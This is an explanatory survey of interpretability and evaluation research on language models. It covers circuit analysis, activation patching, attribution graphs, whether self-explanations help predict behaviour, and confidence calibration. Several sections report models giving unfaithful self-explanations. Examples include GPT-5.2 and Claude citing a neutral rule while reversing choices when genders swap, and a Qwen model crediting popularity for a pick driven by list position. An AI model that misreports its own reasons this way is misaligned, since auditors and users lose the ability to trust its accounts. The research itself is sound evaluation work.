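Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the units in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways. The researchers then took two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

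The 85 circuits are less worrying, because a network can contain several parts that are each sufficient, like the two flags. The interchange intervention result is more worrying, because these interventions are supposed to distinguish between algorithms, and here two incompatible algorithms both got perfect scores.

The network was a toy, but larger networks had more valid explanations. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem of having several valid ones. Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to such models.

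Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This should satisfy an engineer who wants to change an output, but it won't satisfy an auditor who asks whether a bank's network infers ethnicity from postcodes when it produces a refusal, if one perfect explanation includes that step and another doesn't.

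### Maps that do the computing themselves

An alignment map can make causal abstraction too easy to satisfy. Suppose the network for (a + b) × c adds first, and an early layer stores only a, b and c, but a researcher believes the layer holds the product a × c. The researcher uses a map that converts the stored values into a × c, b and c, and swaps in the product from the source, 24. With b = 2 and c = 3 from the base, the map converts back to a = 8. The network then calculates (8 + 2) × 3 = 30, as the wrong hypothesis predicts, although only the map computed a × c.

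In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem is general. If the map can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so each layer still contains all the information in the input.

They also demonstrated it on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, although the models could not do the task.

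The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, which can't multiply a by c and so would have exposed the mistake above. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the trivial result, but growing evidence suggests that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. They know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map may be. They did find that as training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. Researchers could therefore report how much simpler the map can be for the trained network than for a random one.

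### Pathways that only patching opens

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. Suppose a credit network has two units. Unit A is 1 for applicants with a permanent contract and 0 for others, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Unit B would raise the score if it were active, but it is 0 for every applicant. Contract type therefore has no effect on any decision.

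A researcher with an alignment map might swap the average of the two units and leave their difference unchanged. If the base applicant has no permanent contract, both units are 0. If the source applicant has one, the average is 0.5. After the swap, both of the base applicant's units are 0.5 and unit B raises the score. The network then seems to use contract type, but only because the patch has activated a pathway that was inactive for every real applicant.

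Makelov and colleagues raised this objection against distributed alignment search. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That reply defends the method as a way to control a model, but it doesn't show that the pathway caused any output before somebody intervened, which is what an applicant or an auditor wants to know.

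Interchange interventions reduce the risk because they use only values that some input produces, a restriction that *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) considers more natural for neural networks. The combination of values can still be new. In the arithmetic example, a sum of 9 ends up in a network where other neurons may still hold a = 1 and b = 2. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the result can lead to different conclusions, and offers tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model out of its normal behaviour. The suppression tests on the Dallas prompt are open to the same objection, since Lindsey and colleagues set internal features to negative multiples of their usual values. A simple precaution is to check whether the patched activations stay within their ordinary range,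 a check that unit B would have failed.

### Where the replacement differs from the original

Another weakness of attribution graphs is that the replacement model may reach the same output as the original model through different steps. Without error nodes, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word in only 50% of test cases. Error nodes make the outputs match exactly by construction, so this match isn't evidence that the steps are the same.

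Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the graphs with the effects of removing internal features from the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers. The tests on particular prompts are also coarse, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest. An answer of "Sacramento" is good evidence that the model has a step representing the state, but not that every arrow in the diagram is correct.

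Treating attention patterns as fixed causes a different kind of failure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended and given three dates to choose from, it correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active after the letter B. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

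Graphs also omit inactive internal features, even when their inactivity matters. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. These are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model invents an answer about somebody it has little information about therefore requires explaining why those features were inactive. Researchers can add them to the graph, but only if they already suspect that they matter. A graph without a suspicious step thus gives an auditor weak evidence that the model is sound. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about using their method to check whether a model is dangerous.

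## Whether explanations of language models help predict their behaviour

Attribution graphs require access to a network's activations and researchers who can label them. A user can instead ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a *self-explanation*, may sound convincing without being faithful to what determined the answer.

Researchers can rarely check directly whether an explanation gives a model's true reasons, because they don't know those reasons. But they can check whether the explanation helps people predict the model's other answers. Suppose the bank has a language model decide on loans. The model refuses the applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and a debt of 10,000, and explains that the debt is too high for the income. If that is the reason, someone who has read the explanation should be better at predicting what the model would decide for the same applicant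 with a debt of 2,000 euros.

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an observer who has seen a model's explanation predicts the model's output on changed inputs. Yanda Chen and colleagues developed this measure for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). The observer, or *predictor*, can be a person or another language model.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

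Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only for predictors who had seen the explanation. That accuracy can be high even if the explanation doesn't help. If the bank's model refuses nine applicants in ten, a predictor who always guesses "refused" will be right 90% of the time.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have each predictor guess twice. The first time, it sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. The second time, it also sees the explanation. The *normalised simulatability gain* is

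(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so they remove a quarter of the errors. A rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of only 0.10. A gain of 1 means predictors are always right when they have the explanation, and a negative gain means the explanations made their predictions worse.

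The explanation has to be relevant to the changed question. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the explanation doesn't help the predictor guess what weight the model would give for the bill.

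Many earlier tests of faithfulness planted a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Newer models increasingly resist such hints, so those tests have little to detect. Tests of whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour don't depend on tricking the model.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven datasets to write short descriptions, each with a question that had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or which group of people a self-driving car should hit. For six of the datasets, the changed input was another real case that differed in at most two features, which kept the changes realistic. This produced 7,000 pairs of questions,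 and five language models served as predictors.

Explanations helped predictors for all 18 models, with average gains ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. Gains were larger for larger Qwen models but showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

The gain varied widely between topics. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse.

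Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Across the ten models in their table, the rate of such explanations ranges from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right beforehand, so the explanation may not have caused the errors in every case.

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving. It chose to swerve when the genders were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way. The preference for staying on course applies equally to both versions, so it can't have decided both answers.

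However, each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal might be random variation. To measure how much this variation matters overall, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the changed questions many times. Always predicting a model's most common answer to each question would have given a gain of 77.8% for the larger Qwen model and 91.0% for the Gemma model. The gain from the explanations was about 35% for both, so inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall.

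Concealed bias was not the usual pattern, although the dilemma looks like a case of it. When the task was to predict income, changing a person's education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used the most relevant features.

### Explanations written by another model

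Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it reflects how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, and Sonnet's on her low salary for someone of her age and education. In the changed version, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's new prediction when they had that model's explanation, and wrong when they had the other model's.

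On average, the difference was much smaller. Self-explanations had gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the model family, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for explanations from other models. The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points was statistically significant in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own reasons. But explanations from other models provided about 90% of the gain, so most of what predictors learned was what any competent model might write about such a case.

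The gain also depended on the predictor. Explanations raised the weakest predictor's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, from 65.0%, and the strongest's by 4.8 points, from 79.4%. The weakest predictor with explanations was still less accurate than the strongest without them.

### What people learn from self-explanations

Predictors in these tests are usually language models, because they are cheaper than people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. It used yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

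With explanations, people's accuracy at predicting the model's behaviour rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants also wrote down how they had reached each prediction. Explanations tended to help when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. They could mislead participants when they included a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous.

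Language models benefited far more than people did as predictors. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. These models first had to judge whether they had enough information to predict, so part of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A gain measured with language models is therefore weak evidence about what a human reader would learn.

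Hong and Roth also varied how they produced the follow-up questions. Language models wrote some freely, while others came from controlled edits, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. People's accuracy improved by 6 points on questions with an added fact and fell by 2 points on those written by GPT-3.5. Each figure is based on only 100 predictions, but the kind of question also affected the results for language models. The kinds with the largest gains differed between the weaker and stronger predictors.

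### Attributions in words against the model's own reasons

Researchers can explain a model's answer by asking the model for its reasons or by computing an attribution and putting it into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares these approaches. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method altered parts of each passage to find the sentence or word that most influenced the answer, and a template was used to state that the model mainly relied on that sentence or word. GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

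The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
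| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A sentence quoted from the passage helped more in predicting the model's behaviour than the model's own justification did. A single word was useless without its context, and rewording the attribution to make it more fluent made it much less useful.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help predictors more than later explanations do. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions, reasoning and later justifications helped language models make predictions about equally well. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations in the Qwen models' final answers helped predictors more than the models' reasoning did, perhaps because the reasoning was about five times as long.

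Much of the predictive value of step-by-step reasoning may also come from the information it gives about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed. The predictor then correctly expected the model to give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded. Consistent with this, Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, and 18.2 points on average when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models' answers.

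### CHIVE: experiments on unexpected behaviour

The experiments so far start from a fixed set of questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start from odd behaviour that nobody planted. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It answers each one 30 times.
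2. *Screen.* Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in any response.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the model answers again 30 times, and the agent compares how often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

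In one investigation, a 50-line script included a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made it in only 1 of 30.

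Further edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma still made the mistake more than half the time. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the parameters do helped little. The agent concluded that Gemma relied on what the names suggest instead of on the arithmetic.

Each investigation can also be used to test predictors. Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. False claims are hard to recognise because the agent thought each of those edits was promising enough to try.

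### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used 1,294 of these claims to test whether access to Gemma's activations helps a predictor. They tried three tools. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about activations, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active internal features. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the text alone or while using a tool up to five times.

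A predictor's score is how often it gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 from the text alone, and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the three tools. The tools didn't help with a second model under study either, or with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of the tools than with the text alone.

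To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues examined the output of the natural-language autoencoder. They checked 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement that the edited feature causes the behaviour for only three (0.6%). The descriptions often mentioned the feature and the behaviour separately, so the predictor had to guess how they were connected. The researchers did not do this analysis for the other two tools.

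Such guesses can be wrong. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting for an unrelated function. From the text alone, the predictor leaned towards the right answer, that changing the default would affect which channel Gemma looked up. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor then concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame and that changing the default would have no effect.

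The same kinds of tools have helped auditors discover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, the activations often contain a concept that reveals the quirk and appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, by contrast, the causes are parts of the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

The result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change activations, such as activation patching, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor is supposed to predict. These methods may still reveal causes that reading activations cannot.

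### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on the investigations. In one form of training, each model received its own response and a claim about an edit, and learned to classify the claim as true or false. Both models improved substantially, even on a kind of conversation absent from the training data, and did about as well as Opus 4.8 given the same text.

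This success doesn't require insight into the model's own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model and a Llama model on the same claims about one of them, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. The training seems to have taught them how the model tends to behave, which another model can learn too. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but they compared explanations from models without such training.

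In the other form of training, the models learned to explain their behaviour in their own words and to cite edits that would change it. Such explanations would be more useful to people, who may not know which edits to ask about, but the results were mixed. On prompts with a planted hint, the larger model's accuracy at identifying whether the hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model did not improve.

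On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which would have predicted better from the conversation alone. The models named specific edits with great confidence but were often wrong. Before training, their explanations helped none of the five predictors.

### Why the two studies disagree

The failure of untrained models' explanations conflicts with the results of Mayne and colleagues, who found a gain of 29.2% from the explanations of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The other study tested the same model and found no benefit.

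Differences in predictor strength can't account for this. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, strong predictors benefited less but still benefited. The predictors in the CHIVE experiment ranged from a small Gemma model to Opus 4.8, and the untrained models' explanations didn't help even the weak ones. Karvonen and colleagues ran their models without step-by-step reasoning, but so did Mayne and colleagues with their Gemma models, whose explanations still helped.

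Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the tasks. The description of a patient contains about a dozen labelled features, so an explanation that ranks the important ones covers most changes a predictor will face. An explanation of the randomNum mistake has to single out two parameter names in a long script. CHIVE also selects for unexpected behaviour, which favours cases where the obvious explanation is wrong.

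Some of Mayne and colleagues' own results support this view. They ran a further test on questions about social stereotypes, using changes generated by a language model. The gains for two models were 9.4% and 2.9%, compared with about 35% on the main datasets.

The choice of changed inputs probably matters as well. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which it stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%, so part of the gain came from correcting a general tendency to expect too many changes. That correction would help little in CHIVE, where half the claims are true and predictors have to tell effective edits from plausible ones that failed.

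Nobody has yet applied CHIVE's method of choosing edits to simple tabular decisions. Doing so would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the edits. For now, the evidence supports using self-explanations to predict routine decisions, such as those on loan applications, but not to find out why a model did something strange in a long conversation.

### Whether prediction is enough for faithfulness

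A wrong prediction can be good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. In another investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, a Qwen model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. With the show at the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Anyone who believed the reasoning would have wrongly predicted that the show's position didn't matter.

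Correct predictions are weaker evidence. The program described earlier approves applicants with a permanent contract and ignores their pension, but every real applicant has both or neither. An explanation that cites the pension would be false, yet a predictor could use it to anticipate the decision for every real applicant. Exposing the error would require an artificial application, such as one with a pension but no permanent contract. Mayne and colleagues have good reasons to prefer realistic inputs, but this preference means their test can miss such errors.

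Predicting a model's answers reveals even less about its internal steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't carry the 1 when it adds 36 and 59, but if it claimed that it did, a reader could still use that false explanation to correctly predict its answers to other sums. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating explanations only as claims about behaviour.

An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict the model's behaviour. In a dilemma where both options would kill five people, GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing the first one arbitrarily. This may well be true, but it doesn't help predict the model's other choices. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't assess such an explanation, and suggest asking the model the same question repeatedly to see whether its choices vary.

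An explanation that lets people predict a model's next decision may be enough for a loan applicant, but not for an auditor who needs to know whether the model used a forbidden feature.

An explanation's predictive value also does not show whether the model's answer is right. Mayne and colleagues had the models rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. But the models' answers were correct in 57.3% of the high-confidence cases and 67.8% of the much rarer low-confidence cases.

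## What a model's confidence means and how it is checked

The models that Mayne and colleagues studied reported more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A single output isn't enough to detect this fault, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong about one time in ten when it reports a confidence of 0.9. Checking confidence requires many outputs that someone has marked as correct or wrong.

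### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is the probability it gives that its output is correct. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct. For example, a calibrated model is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.9. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts outputs into bins by confidence and computes

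ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model gives 60 outputs a confidence of 0.9, and 75% of them are correct. It gives another 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 65% of those are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. This figure depends on how the outputs are binned. With all 100 in one bin, average confidence is 0.78 and the share correct is 0.71, so the error falls to 0.07 because underconfidence in the smaller group cancels some of the overconfidence in the larger one.

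The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If the true chance of being correct is p and the model states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q equals p, so exaggerating confidence never improves the expected score. The term p(1 − p) remains even then, so scores from easy and hard sets of questions aren't comparable.

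Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Model | Share correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
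|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 71% | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| Always says 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Says 0.9 for half its outputs (90% correct) and 0.5 for the rest (50% correct) | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence cannot be used to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give a similar example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* and argue that research on language models has focused too much on calibration. Calibration is also easier to fix than this separation. Replacing the first model's 0.9 with 0.75 and its 0.6 with 0.65 would remove the calibration error but leave the AUROC at 0.56.

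### The refused applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

The loan formula gives the refused applicant a repayment probability of 0.20. If the formula is calibrated, about 20 of 100 such applicants would repay. But the bank refuses them all, so it never learns how many would have. Its records cover only people who score at least 0, and even perfect predictions for them wouldn't test the formula on people who score below 0.

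Perhaps 40 of the 100 refused applicants would repay. Retraining won't correct the mistake, because the new data also come only from people the bank accepted. Credit-scoring specialists call estimating these missing outcomes *reject inference*, and it always requires an assumption about how refused applicants resemble accepted ones. The bank could look at how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those lenders may have chosen them for reasons that the bank's formula leaves out.

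The bank can test the formula directly by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it made 100 loans to people with a predicted repayment probability of 0.20, about 12 to 28 repayments would be compatible with the formula, while 40 would be strong evidence against it. The bank would expect about 80 of these borrowers to default, which would be expensive for the bank and may be worse for the borrowers. Until somebody runs such a test, the confidence of 0.80 in this refusal is an extrapolation.

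### Noise, missing data and unstable explanations

A probability of 0.20 can reflect noise in the outcome. Two applicants with the same income, debt and years in the job may have different outcomes because one of them falls ill. This uncertainty is called *aleatoric*, and no amount of additional data on those three features would remove it.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a person's sex and minimum age. They asked the models to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers could calculate the true probability from American life tables. Even the best possible guesses would be within the given range only 56.8% of the time on average.

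*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as records accumulate. Suppose the bank has hardly ever lent to anyone with a debt above 50,000 euros. Three formulas may fit its records about equally well but give such an applicant repayment probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The bank uses only one formula, so it gets a single probability, which looks as precise as the probability for any other applicant.

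The explanation can be uncertain as well. Because LIME relies on random changes to the input, it might report that debt lowered a neural network's score by 1.6 points on one run and 2.3 on the next, although the network's output is the same both times. The loan formula's attributions, by contrast, are exact, but nobody knows whether this applicant would repay. Confidence in an output therefore doesn't measure confidence in its explanation. A lender could estimate confidence in the explanation by repeating the explanation method and reporting the range of results.

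### Temperature scaling and conformal sets

*Temperature scaling* corrects a model's confidence after training. It divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score / T))

An analyst picks the T that best fits cases with known outcomes. With T = 2, the refused applicant's score of −1.4 gives a repayment probability of 0.33 instead of 0.20. The sign of the score doesn't change, so neither does the decision. With two possible outcomes, the order of applicants also stays the same, so the method can't improve how well the score ranks them.

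In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a temperature of 16.5 lowered GPT-4.1's average confidence on 554 decisions from 0.97 to 0.53, close to the 53% that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.442 to 0.157, so confidence and accuracy still differed at some confidence levels even though their averages were close. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct decisions from incorrect ones, hardly changed, going from 0.644 to 0.623.

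*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible outcomes instead of a number, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For a 90% guarantee, the bank could take 99 past borrowers and calculate, for each, 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. It puts these errors in order and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For each new applicant, the set then contains every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3:

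- An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.73 gets the set {repays}.
- An applicant at 0.60 gets {repays, defaults}, so the model can't settle the case at this level.

The guarantee is an average across applicants, so the sets might be right for 95% of older applicants and 75% of younger ones. It also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the 99 cases. The refused applicant gets the set {defaults}, which looks conclusive, but the guarantee doesn't cover this applicant because all 99 were people the bank had accepted.

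### Three ways to get confidence from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If it gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8, that figure can serve as its confidence. However, the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Austin" and "The city of Austin", and the probability is split between them. Michael and colleagues point out another problem with models that reason before answering. Once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token C becomes very likely whether or not it is right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that most providers of leading models don't give users access to token probabilities.

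A model's measured calibration depends on how analysts define confidence. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the raw probability of the chosen letter or divide it by the total probability of all valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that this choice changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066.

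Measuring confidence by agreement among samples requires no access to the model's internals. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives "Austin" in eight, its confidence is 0.8. This method requires generating ten answers instead of one and works poorly for outputs that are hard to compare, such as long programs. It also measures how consistently the model answers, so a model that repeats a mistake can receive a high confidence score.

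*Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model outputs, as a number or a phrase, when prompted for it. It is easy to obtain for any kind of output, but it varies with the prompt, and the numbers tend to be round. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the numbers from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%.

Three studies that used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, give an idea of how well each method discriminates. The first row comes from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), the second from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), and the others from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026).

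| AUROC | Verbalized | Token probabilities | Agreement with three more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.554 | 0.701 | – |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.75 | – |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.956 | – | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.937 | – | 0.790 |

The smallest model's stated confidence was nearly useless, although its token probabilities carried some information. For the two stronger models, asking for their confidence worked better than checking whether extra samples agreed with the answer. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. With so few errors on 99 questions, the exact figures could easily change in a larger test. Using three samples also allows only four levels of agreement.

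Meyer and colleagues also asked about the same fixed answers in different words, for example by requesting the probability of being wrong and subtracting it from 1. Rewording the question changed the confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that used this threshold to send uncertain answers to a human would have treated those answers differently because of the wording alone.

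Zhang and colleagues add the model's track record. Their method finds the 50 past tasks most similar to the new one in content and stated confidence, and calculates how many the model got right. It then shows the model this record, prompts it for a revised confidence, and averages the two figures. This corrects a model that gives a confidence of 0.9 on tasks where it usually succeeds six times in ten. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the method separated correct outputs from incorrect ones at least as well as agreement among ten samples did. It requires graded past outputs, so it can't be used in cases like the refused applicants.

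### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared the verbalized confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, a benchmark they call ConfidenceBench. A quarter of the questions are about physical scenes, a quarter are precise calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

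Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than the guesser even though they answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly.

Because the score also depends on accuracy, each model's score can be compared with what it would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, so this baseline would be 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18, and varying its confidence improved on that. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69.4% of the time, which gives a baseline of 0.212. It scored 0.213, so varying its confidence gained nothing.

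The human baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer scored 0.105 and had the lowest ECE. The paper concludes that two models beat the human, but a difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. Another volunteer might also have done much better or worse.

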